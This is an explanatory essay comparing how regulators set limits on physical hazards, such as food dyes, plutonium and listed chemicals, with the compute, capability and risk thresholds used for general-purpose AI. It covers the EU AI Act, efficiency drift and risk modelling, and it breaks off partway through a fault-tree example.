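# Why physical-hazard threshold methods struggle with general-purpose AI systems

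## How limits on physical hazards are set, and what AI developers have borrowed

In safety regulation, a threshold is a value fixed in advance at which a duty begins or a permission ends. Food regulators have thresholds for many additives, nuclear inspectors for plutonium and uranium, and members of the Chemical Weapons Convention for lists of toxic chemicals. Over the past few years, AI companies and lawmakers have also adopted thresholds. They set a level of computing power, ability or estimated risk at which an AI model needs more scrutiny or stronger safeguards.

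*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts on 98 statements about AI thresholds. Most agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, but they disagreed about how to set them, and some doubted that thresholds are an appropriate tool for AI.

### One food colour, from rat study to supermarket shelf

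Setting a limit on a physical hazard takes roughly seven steps. Regulators choose a unit, work out how harm varies with the amount, set a level, leave a safety margin, measure people's exposure or the amount held at sites, enforce the limit, and revise it when the evidence changes. Quinoline Yellow, a synthetic food colour (E 104 in Europe), has been through all seven.

Regulators state the limit for a dye as an "acceptable daily intake", measured in milligrams of dye per kilogram of body weight per day. EFSA, the European Food Safety Authority, defines this as an estimate of how much of a substance a person can consume daily over a lifetime without appreciable risk to health. Dividing by body weight puts rats, small children and adults on one scale, and "daily over a lifetime" specifies the pattern of eating the limit covers.

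The next step is dose-response assessment. According to the UK's Committee on Toxicity, it relates exposure to adverse health outcomes and yields a starting point for the limit. The traditional starting point is the "no observed adverse effect level". As EUFIC's *What Is an Acceptable Daily Intake (ADI)?* explains, this is the highest intake at which the studies showed no adverse effect, and toxicologists take it from the most sensitive relevant effect in the most sensitive species of test animal.

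The decisive evidence on the yellow dye was a long-term rat study with a breeding phase, which earlier committees had apparently not considered. An expert panel reviewed it in EFSA's *Scientific Opinion on the re-evaluation of Quinoline Yellow (E 104)* (2009). The rats ate feed containing up to 5% dye. Second-generation males weighed less than untreated rats at 1,000 and 2,500 mg per kg of body weight a day, but the panel saw no adverse effect in adults at 250 mg. The pups were more sensitive. At 250 mg, slightly fewer survived, and they gained a little less weight while nursing. The panel found no adverse effect in pups at 50 mg. Harm may have begun anywhere between 50 and 250 mg, and the panel used the lower dose.

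It then divided by 100, the customary allowance for differences between animals and people and between one person and another:

50 mg/kg a day ÷ 100 = 0.5 mg/kg a day

0.5 mg/kg a day × 70 kg = 35 mg a day for a 70 kg adult

For a child of 15 kg, the same calculation gives 7.5 mg. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, uses the same divisor by default. Its section *Safety factors to be considered* limits an additive to a hundredth of the largest amount shown to be harmless to test animals, unless someone submits evidence that justifies a different factor.

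The new European limit was twenty times stricter than the old one. Two expert committees had settled on 10 mg per kg in the 1980s, or 700 mg a day for the same adult. The panel noted that sensitive people may react even to doses within the new limit.

Some of the evidence did not change the limit. A study by McCann and colleagues had reported more hyperactivity in 8- and 9-year-olds who consumed a mixture of colours that included Quinoline Yellow. The effect was small and inconsistent, and nobody could tell which ingredient in the mixture was responsible, so the panel agreed with an earlier EFSA opinion that the finding could not justify a new limit. Some recent tests for genetic damage gave reassuring results, but the panel called their relevance to the dye in food unclear because 85–91% of the test batch was one chemical form of the dye that makes up only about 15% of the food-grade product.

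After setting the limit, the panel estimated how much dye people were eating by combining records of individuals' diets with the highest dye levels that agencies and manufacturers had reported in each kind of food. Children in nine European countries took in an average of 0.45 to 2.0 mg per kg a day, depending on the country, and children near the top of the range took in 1.1 to 4.1. British adults averaged 0.5, and heavy consumers of soft drinks took in 1.2. By these estimates, the typical child in most of these countries exceeded the new limit, and some children exceeded it several times over.

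Inspectors can measure the dye in a product more easily than the amount a person consumes, so the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 232/2012* (2012) converted the daily intake limit into maximum concentrations for each type of food, which applied from 1 June 2013. Flavoured drinks may contain up to 10 mg of the dye per litre. At that concentration, the 70 kg adult reaches the daily limit after three and a half litres, and the 15 kg child after three quarters of a litre. Chewing gum may contain up to 30 mg per kilogram. The Commission aimed to cut concentrations by the same factor as the daily intake limit, but it made exceptions for traditional products that add little to total intake, such as the sugar-coated nuts eaten at weddings and communions, which may contain up to 300 mg per kilogram.

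In *Refined exposure assessment for Quinoline Yellow (E 104)*, EFSA examined whether the cuts had worked. The Commission had withdrawn permission for some uses and reduced the permitted levels for the rest by factors of 1.1 to 50. EFSA had 6,266 laboratory results from food samples, but industry supplied usage levels for only 6 of the 28 food categories. Average and high intakes were below 0.5 mg per kg for every population group under all three sets of assumptions EFSA tried.

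Experts still disagree about the number. According to *Quinoline Yellow*, a page from the colour manufacturers' trade association IACM, the joint expert committee of the UN's food and health agencies set an acceptable intake for the same dye in 2016 of up to 3 mg per kg per day, six times the European figure. But both bodies express their limits in the same unit, so the limits can be compared directly, and a new feeding study would be relevant to both.

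### Nuclear material, chemicals, pathogens and exports

Other fields follow broadly the same procedure with different units, though some don't use a dose. The table gives one example from each field.

| Field | What regulators look at | An example of the line | What happens at the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Kilograms of material, by type and enrichment | 8 kg of plutonium; 25 kg of uranium-235 at 20% enrichment or more, 75 kg below 20% | The figure helps determine how often inspectors visit |
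| Chemical weapons control | Named chemicals, and the amount of each | One tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals per country | A country may not hold more at any time, or make more in a year |
| Biosafety | Named pathogens, and the work a laboratory does with them | Four levels of containment | The laboratory must have the precautions for its level |
| Export control | Technical performance of a product | A stated speed, precision or range | The exporter needs a licence |

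The nuclear row comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian material to weapons. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This amount is larger than a chain reaction alone would require because it allows for material lost in processing. It also depends on enrichment, the share of uranium that is the isotope uranium-235. For uranium enriched to 20% or more, a significant quantity contains a third as much uranium-235 as it does for uranium below 20%. The agency estimates that a country would need 7 to 10 days to turn highly enriched uranium metal into weapon parts, compared with 3 to 12 months for uranium below 20%.

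Even when a limit is set in an objective unit such as kilograms, someone has to choose the number. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium and the IAEA uses 8 kg because they make different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA moved to 4 kg, its inspectors would have to visit about twice as often. Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded, which he says makes the figure politically charged. The threshold therefore reflects budgets as well as bomb design, and he argues that countries should keep asking whether it leaves a gap in the system.

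Chemical arms control combines a list with quantities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, sorts chemicals into three schedules. OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* lists the criteria for placing a chemical, including its toxicity, its history as a weapon, its role in making other listed chemicals, and how much legitimate industry uses it. Schedule 1 is for substances with little or no peaceful use. Schedule 3, as OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* explains, is for substances that industry uses widely, such as phosgene, a gas armies have used as a weapon and manufacturers need for polycarbonate plastics.

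Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a factory can handle much more of a common chemical than of a rare and deadly one before it has to declare it. For Schedule 2, the middle group, guidance from the British authority for the convention (UKNA, 2025) puts the declaration threshold at 1 kg, 100 kg or one tonne, depending on the chemical, and international inspectors gain the right to visit at ten times those amounts. For Schedule 3, the *Threshold List of Chemicals under Schedule-3* from the Indian authority, NACWC, puts declaration at more than 30 tonnes a year and inspection above 200 tonnes. The schedules and their thresholds only determine which chemicals are checked, and the convention defines chemical weapons separately.

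Biosafety and export control are less like the regulation of food additives. A small sample of a pathogen can multiply into a large one, so regulators set rules for the organism and the work people do with it. Export officials consider what a machine or chip can do, whoever made it, and set the threshold on a measurable feature of its performance. Export control is therefore the closest to AI, where the worry is also about what a product can do.

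### Three kinds of AI threshold

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. The same model may write text, generate images and produce computer code, and people often adapt it to more specialised work. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called "frontier" models.

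*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three types of threshold that developers and regulators can use, based on what each measures.

A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can count these operations easily and forecast the total early in a project. The European Union's AI Act already contains such a threshold. Koessler and her co-authors regard training compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter, to pick out models to examine more closely.

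A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a policy in 2023 that matched specific abilities to specific safety measures. The clearest recent case is in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. This threshold is described in words, "meaningful help to a novice", whereas the food panel used a number. The companies' reasoning is similar to that behind the IAEA's significant quantity, which is also based on a possibility that nobody can rule out.

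People define "capability threshold" differently. Schuett and colleagues defined it for their respondents as a combination of an ability and adequate safeguards, and warned that others take it to mean the ability alone. The difference affects what a company would report. If a model acquires a dangerous skill and its developer already has good protections in place, the developer may not have crossed the threshold under the first definition, but under the second it has crossed it and responded properly.

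A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm itself. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a limit on how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a stated amount of economic damage. Aviation and nuclear power regulators already use such numerical limits. Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. The European dye rules similarly pair a daily intake, which reflects the regulators' goal, with a concentration in the bottle that inspectors can check.

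### From the Seoul commitments to company frameworks

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They publicly agreed to "set out thresholds at which severe risks posed by a model or system" would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated (quoted in Koessler et al.). The companies could define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people would use the model, or a mixture of these. Governments at the summit separately stated that they also intended to identify thresholds.

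A few developers, including Anthropic, had begun to define thresholds by capability before sixteen companies committed to the practice in Seoul. Anthropic's policy dates from the year before. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a Frontier AI Safety Framework in 2025, a document that describes how the company plans to manage risks as its models grow more capable. Most such measures remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have started to write some of them into law.

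AI companies have borrowed the idea of a fixed point that triggers a fixed response, but much less of the oversight around it. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. In those four industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, developers must show that their products meet it, and outside inspectors check at the start and again later. In AI, they found mainly self-governance, with loosely defined conditions that might or might not lead to loosely defined action. An AI company writing a voluntary framework sets its own threshold and usually decides for itself whether a model has crossed it, whereas a food company cannot choose the acceptable daily intake of the yellow dye in its lemonade.

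Some of this may be because the field is young. Behrens and Özcan note that several industries got their safety limits surprisingly late, often after an accident. The United States, for example, introduced safety procedures for federally owned dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. Experts also want change. Those surveyed by Schuett and colleagues generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. But even if regulators took over all these tasks, they would still need something to measure and a reason to trust the measurement.

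### What the physical methods rely on

Physical limits depend on five conditions. No field meets all of them perfectly, and the cases above already include some strained ones.

A limit has to be set in a unit that tracks harm. More dye means more risk to the rat pups, at least above some dose, and more plutonium brings a country nearer to a bomb. Regulators need to be confident that a lower number means less danger, because otherwise cutting a limit from 10 to 0.5 may not reduce the danger at all. They don't need to know the exact shape of the relation, and it doesn't have to be linear.

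A measurement must not depend on who takes it. Two competent laboratories that test the same bottle of lemonade should report about the same concentration, whatever they hoped to find. People can still disagree about where to set the limit. Those who dispute whether it should be 4 or 8 kg of plutonium, for example, can agree on how much a given sample weighs.

A test result applies only if the thing being used is the same as the thing that was tested. A finding about a chemical will still hold next year because the chemical won't have changed. When the test batch of Quinoline Yellow turned out to differ from the food-grade dye, the panel could no longer say what the result meant for food.

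A limit works only if the people who use the product are not trying to defeat it, or if the regulator has some way to catch those who are. Toxicologists can mostly assume the first, since people rarely try to eat more food colouring than is safe. The IAEA expects that a country might cheat, so its inspectors look for falsified records, dummy fuel assemblies in place of real ones, and material removed in many small amounts. They have a chance of detecting this because the missing material leaves a gap in the accounts.

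Finally, regulators must be able to separate the harmful item from the useful ones. A manufacturer can take the dye out of lemonade and still sell lemonade. A country can give up nearly all Schedule 1 chemicals with little harm to its industry. Phosgene is harder because the same gas is used to make plastics and as a weapon, so the convention sets high tonnage thresholds and requires declarations and inspections instead of banning it.

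## Why AI capability has no equivalent of dose or quantity

A physical limit starts with a unit, and mass is an unusually good one. Masses add up. Two buildings with 4 kg of plutonium each hold 8 kg together, so inspectors can total what a country has. More is generally worse. Zero means none of the substance is present, so ratios are meaningful, which is why the food panel could divide a rat's dose by 100. By contrast, 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero on that scale is the freezing point of water. Two competent laboratories get about the same reading when they measure a mass. Plutonium also doesn't multiply or vanish in transit, so whatever leaves one site should turn up at another.

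Mass is an imperfect measure of hazard too. People fall ill from too little iron as well as too much, and the IAEA has to count uranium differently depending on its enrichment. Regulators could correct for both problems by adding a second number.

There are at least four candidates for such a unit in AI. One is training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, which compute thresholds are based on. Another is the number of parameters, the values that are adjusted during training and together make up the model. The other two are scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and the length of the tasks a model can finish.

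| Property | Mass | Training compute | Parameters | Benchmark score | Task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts add up | Yes | Within one model's training, but not across models | No | No | No |
| More is generally worse | Yes | Roughly, among models of the same date | Loosely | If the test resembles the harm | If the tasks resemble the harm |
| True zero and meaningful ratios | Yes | For operations, but not for ability | For size, but not for ability | No | For minutes, but not for ability |
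| Different measurers agree | Yes | Roughly, if they have the records | Yes, if they have the file | Only with the same set-up | Only with the same set-up |
| Can be accounted for as it moves | Yes | No | No | No | No |

### Parameters, test scores and task lengths

Parameter count is the easiest measure of capability to rule out. Anyone who has the model file can count the parameters, but a larger model can be less capable than a smaller one. In 2022, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla outperformed the company's 280-billion-parameter Gopher because DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on about four times as much text.

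Benchmark scores are closer to what regulators care about, since they reflect what a model can do. But the percentage of questions a model gets right isn't an amount of ability. Doubling a score from 40% to 80% means the model answers twice as many questions correctly from a somewhat arbitrary set, not that it has twice the ability. The score also can't exceed 100%, however capable the model becomes. Scores can't simply be added either, since two models that each score 40% may fail on the same questions and so fall short of 80% together.

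Researchers can put many benchmarks on one scale. A common formula for this comes from educational testing:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here, a is how sharply a task separates strong candidates from weak ones. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because only the difference between the two matters, so the zero is arbitrary. Doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every a also changes no prediction, so the size of the unit is arbitrary too. A scale like this can rank models and show that one gap is wider than another, but it gives no meaning to "a hundredth of this model's ability", and a hundredth is what the food panel needed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports directly observed gains of 0.1 to 1.6 "capability units" a year, with a median of about 0.4.

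Choosing what to test is also harder for a general-purpose model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) compares these models with systems built for one job, such as scoring loan applications. For a loan-scoring system, evaluators know what to test and what kind of input the system will receive, and a second team can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single job, so evaluators test broad abilities such as reasoning, and the results are often only weakly linked to any particular real task. Scores also change with how evaluators set up the test.

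Task length is a more promising measure because its unit, time, has a true zero, but it still doesn't behave like a dose. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Two hours is twice one hour, but a model with a two-hour horizon isn't twice as dangerous as one with a one-hour horizon, and two one-hour models don't add up to a two-hour model. The horizon also depends on the chosen success rate. At 80% instead of 50%, the same model's horizon would be several times shorter. The tasks have mostly been in software, so a long horizon is weak evidence that a model could, for example, help someone grow a virus.

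### The 10^25 and 10^26 lines

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that up to January 2025, AI-specific thresholds had mostly used training compute, the remaining candidate.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, describe two ways to estimate the figure. One starts from the model. A standard rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data:

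6 × 100 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens = 9 × 10^24 operations

The other method starts from the hardware. Ten thousand chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, and that use 40% of their capacity for useful work, do 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second and reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. The two methods should roughly agree, but Erben and colleagues point out that the operations in complex model designs are hard to count and that the field needs standard methods.

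*Article 51* of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on, according to Koessler and colleagues. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, mainly to postpone its rules on high-risk systems, but Ansari's *Beyond Training* (September 2026) still lists the 10^25 threshold as in force.

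The United States set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers of models trained with more than that to notify the government before development, and to report how they secured the model and what their safety tests found. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model.

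Training compute suited regulators for several reasons. Developers can forecast it before a model exists, when there is nothing yet to test. It also fitted the controls that governments already had. Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage* that agencies write export controls as numerical thresholds, enforce them by licensing shipments, and audit them by inspecting equipment. These methods work for chips but not for an intention to misuse a model. Researchers had also found that the performance of language models improved fairly predictably as developers increased model size, data and compute together, so compute seemed a reasonable summary of how advanced a model was.

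Wang and colleagues argue that people use general-purpose models for so many different things that the only features the models reliably share are technical ones, such as compute and size. A regulator who wants one rule for all of them therefore has little else to base it on.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for a way to pause AI development, adds that tests for dangerous abilities can miss kinds of failure nobody has thought of. A compute limit applies even if nobody has foreseen the failure.

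Proposals that measure AI training in the same unit still set different thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them specify a threshold above which training would be prohibited, and these range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference. By comparison, the two official figures for plutonium, 4 and 8 kg, differ by a factor of two.

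Regulators also have no instrument for measuring training compute. Ansari's earlier paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), notes that existing regimes rely on numbers that developers report. None has an independent technical way to check those numbers or to find undeclared training runs. This is a weakness in enforcement more than in the unit. An inspector with the chip records could check the reported compute, but could not do the same for "meaningful help to a novice".

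### How training compute drifts away from harm

The trouble with the unit itself is that the same number of operations buys more ability each year. Developers find better model designs, better data and better ways to train. If their efficiency improves threefold a year, then ability that took 10^25 operations needs fewer as time goes on:

after one year: 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

after two years: 10^25 ÷ 9 ≈ 1.1 × 10^24

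So two years from now, a developer could reach the same ability with about a ninth of the compute, well under the European threshold. Weapon designers may also learn to use less than 8 kg of plutonium, which is part of the argument over the 4 kg figure, but the physics of the chain reaction limits how far they can reduce it. Nobody has found a comparable minimum for the compute an AI ability requires.

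Threefold a year is a mid-range guess, and published estimates vary a lot. The best known comes from Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 compared language models released at different times by their compute and by how well they predicted text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts their result at a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or about 2.7-fold a year. It also argues that the gain depends on scale. For very small models, trained with about 10^16 operations, progress over the decade might have been only 20-fold, or 1.35-fold a year, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware over the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute, and found yearly savings of 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold.

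| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | Compute needed after two years, starting from 10^25 | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35-fold | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, very small models | 5.5 × 10^24 | 7.7 years |
| 2.7-fold | Ho and colleagues' ten-year estimate | 1.4 × 10^24 | 2.3 years |
| 3-fold | Worked example | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
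| 10-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median of direct comparisons | 1.0 × 10^23 | 1 year |

None of these rates is solid. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* calls its own direct method quite unreliable, and warns that careless use could produce an annual gain of 5^12, or about 244 million, by compounding a fivefold monthly saving over twelve months. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, questions the estimate by Ho and colleagues. Developers decide how much compute to use partly based on how good their methods are, and outsiders can't fully observe those methods, so the data may mix the effects of compute and methods. The 1.35-fold figure probably matters least here, because it describes models a billion times below the European line.

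Lowering the threshold by a fixed factor every year might not work, because progress may come in a few large jumps that no annual schedule would match. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of compute, to the switch from an older kind of network, the LSTM, to the transformer that language models use today. It attributes most of the rest to a better balance between model size and data. The estimates by Ho and colleagues also concern how well models predict text in general, so they may not hold for any particular dangerous skill.

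Like efficiency gains, distillation changes how much ability a given amount of compute can produce. A developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, so that the small model picks up some of the large one's ability for much less compute. European guidelines partly address this. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a smaller variant still counts as general-purpose if the larger model behind it did. But the bar for being classed as general-purpose is lower than the bar for being classed as a systemic risk.

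Users can also use more compute after training. A model may do better if it reasons for longer, or if someone runs it many times and keeps the best result. Suppose it solves a problem on 5% of tries, the tries are independent, and the user can tell a right answer from a wrong one. In 50 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%, with no increase in training compute. Ansari gives a hypothetical example of a capability that would need 10^26 training operations if the model answered in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it worked longer on each answer. Ansari also found that none of the EU Act, the revoked US order and Britain's emerging code addressed compute at the time of use.

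Small models built for one purpose are the last source of drift. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine's military uses models with millions of parameters, roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on processors about 14 times less powerful than a high-end data-centre chip. They also describe a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to identify radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers. A compute threshold near 10^25 would not cover such systems, and the European threshold was never meant to, because it applies to general-purpose models. These examples are therefore a good argument against using compute to measure the military danger of AI as a whole, but a weaker one against using it to sort general-purpose models.

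### Did compute become the objective?

Gupta and Reddie think American policymakers treated compute as a measure of danger. In their account, the government was worried about weapons but never settled what "AI weaponization" meant, and it gradually substituted compute, which it could count, for the harm it wanted to prevent. Biden's order, for example, was justified by the risk of biological weapons and cyberattacks, but a count of operations triggered its duties.

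Gupta and Reddie argue that the policy was easy to reverse because the government had never specified which weapons the limits were meant to prevent, and so didn't have to show that the danger had passed. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a framework that rationed advanced chips by country and restricted the export of some trained models, chosen mainly by training compute. Within four months, under a new administration, the department announced that it would rescind the framework, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomacy. In December 2025, the government allowed sales of high-end Nvidia chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue.

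A rule with no stated harm is probably hard to defend, but a better definition might not have saved this one. A new administration with different priorities can drop even a rule that defines its target carefully, and governments do this fairly often in fields where the measurements are excellent.

Defenders of compute thresholds say they never meant compute to measure danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter, not to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Heim and Koessler take the same view in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), and want regulators to update the threshold and add other measures as the technology changes.

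This describes the European rule fairly well. A provider above 10^25 can contest the presumption by showing that its model's abilities don't pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the line if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact. Catching a harmless model leads to some unneeded paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous one is worse, and the rule will miss more of them as efficiency improves unless the Commission designates those models individually or lowers the line. At the same time, frontier developers keep using more compute, so more models end up above the line. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months. Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the number when technical progress makes that necessary. *EU Commission sets 2026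 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review among the Commission's priorities for the year, but Bertuzzi found that the Commission had not committed to a change. Raising the line would spare the Commission many ordinary models but would also let through more of the efficient ones.

The defence doesn't cover proposals to ban training above some number of operations, because those proposals use compute as the limit itself. *The Closing Window* (2026) says that training thresholds work only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters of chips and any model that developers can train below the threshold remains safe. Efficiency gains threaten both conditions. Developers may also learn to spread one large training run over many small clusters, each of them permitted.

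Gupta and Reddie say that compute still matters. They want governments to test what combinations of data, algorithms and chips can do, and then set compute limits based on the results. If a test showed that a dangerous task was possible on mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would have to update its thresholds. Both sides would therefore keep a compute number but make it depend on tests of ability. Those tests share the problems of benchmark scores, and Gupta and Reddie admit that developers could optimise for them.

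### Copying leaves nothing missing

A model is a file, so even a perfect measure of its ability would lack one property of mass. At two bytes per parameter, a 100-billion-parameter model takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

To check for missing material, nuclear inspectors take what a plant had at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they find. A plant that starts with 100 kg of material, receives 10 kg and ships 30 kg should hold 80 kg. If inspectors find only 72 kg, 8 kg is unaccounted for.

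The same sum is useless for a model, because a thief who copies the file leaves the company's inventory unchanged. The thief can make a thousand more copies, and running them doesn't use them up. If the developer publishes the parameters, anyone can legally copy and run the model, and the developer can't recall it.

A company can still guard its model by restricting access, logging what people with access do and watching for large transfers out of its network. But these security measures only work if they catch the copying while it happens. An inventory check a month later can reveal missing plutonium, whereas the only evidence that a model was copied may be a log entry, if the thief left one.

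Nuclear weapons also have a copyable part, the design. Governments keep designs secret but don't rely on secrecy alone, because a design is useless without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Chips are the closest thing AI has to that material. Someone has to make and ship them, and running a thousand copies of a large model takes a lot of them. This is one reason to keep controlling hardware even if training compute is a poor measure of danger. Hardware controls help less with models small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

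Regulators could also count users. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the European Commission, proposes a way to measure a model's "reach". Reach is closer to exposure than to dose, like the estimates of how much lemonade children drink. It suits harms that grow with the number of users, such as a bias that affects everyone who asks a model for advice. It is less suited to biological weapons, because helping a single user may be enough to cause the harm.

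### Hazards that regulators control without a safe quantity

Like AI, some biological hazards can multiply. With enough food, a bacterium that divides every half hour could leave about 280 trillion descendants after a day. The US select-agent rules, which govern dangerous biological materials, reflect this. They cover both live organisms and toxins, the poisons that some organisms produce. Toxins do not multiply, and a researcher can hold small amounts without coming under the rules, such as up to 1 mg of botulinum neurotoxin or 1,000 mg of ricin. The rules exempt some weakened strains of live organisms, but they cover dangerous strains in any amount.

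The rules control access instead of quantity. Laboratories must register and report thefts and losses, the FBI screens the people who will handle the agents, and officials approve transfers in advance. Laboratories also keep inventories of live agents in long-term storage, but they record the number of containers, such as vials, rather than the amount, as they do for toxins. An inventory of vials will show if one is stolen, but not if someone takes a tiny sample from one and grows more, so the rules depend heavily on limiting who has access to the agents.

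AI developers could copy much of this, and some of it resembles what a careful company does with its most capable models. But a regulator who knows an organism's name can look up roughly what it does to people, because doctors and scientists have studied the disease, while nobody knows what a new model can do until someone has tested it. An AI regulator who stopped using quantity would still have to find out which models needed strict security.

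Carcinogens pose a different difficulty. For many of them, regulators assume that there is no safe dose, and that any amount adds some risk. The simplest version of this assumption is a straight line:

added risk = slope × dose

Regulators then have no highest harmless dose to divide by 100, and American law sometimes bans the substance instead. Under the Delaney clause, the Food and Drug Administration may not approve a colour additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the amount in food. In January 2025, the agency applied the clause to revoke its approval of Red No. 3 in food. High doses had caused cancer in male rats, though the agency said that the mechanism doesn't occur in people.

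Elsewhere, regulators accept a little risk and argue about how much to allow. The Environmental Protection Agency's health goal for arsenic in drinking water is zero, but its enforceable limit is 10 micrograms per litre. The agency set that limit in 2001 by weighing the illness the limit would prevent against the cost of treating the water.

Regulators can manage without a safe level, but for arsenic they still had a good unit of measurement. The agency could measure micrograms of arsenic in drinking water, and it had reason to think that halving them would reduce the number of cancers. AI has no established safe level and no agreed relationship between capability and harm. An AI regulator who wanted to follow the arsenic example would have to estimate how much harm each increase in capability adds, and the unit would then be expected harm.

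## Estimating harm from capability, and the case for risk thresholds

An AI regulator who set limits in expected harm would need to convert a measured ability, such as a test score, into expected deaths or dollars lost. Toxicologists link dose to harm by experiment. For the yellow dye, they fed rats several doses and counted the pups that survived. No one can run a comparable experiment on an AI model, because it would require releasing the model into many identical societies and counting the cyberattacks.

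Aircraft and reactor designers had a similar problem, because they couldn't wait for enough crashes and meltdowns to measure how often they happen. They worked out the chance of a disaster from the chances of the smaller failures that lead to it, and regulators set limits on that chance. The strongest case for risk thresholds in AI is that developers could estimate risk in the same way.

### Limits on the chance of a disaster

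In US aviation, a failure condition that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, according to Koessler and colleagues. For a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, that is once in 20 years. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such levels, operators must usually make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means spending on safety until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

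Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied these limits from other industries or countries, and that few had systematically weighed costs against benefits. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the yearly chance that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. This hundred-thousandfold spread is wider than the one among proposed bans on AI training, so AI regulators would not be unusual if they couldn't agree on an acceptable level. But aviation and nuclear regulators can at least estimate whether a design meets the level they chose.

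### Fault trees and event trees

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

A fault tree starts from the failure and works backwards to its causes. Suppose a reactor loses its emergency cooling if both of its pumps fail, or if the power supply they share fails. With made-up figures of 1 in 100 for each pump and 1 in 1,000 for the power supply:

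both pumps fail: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

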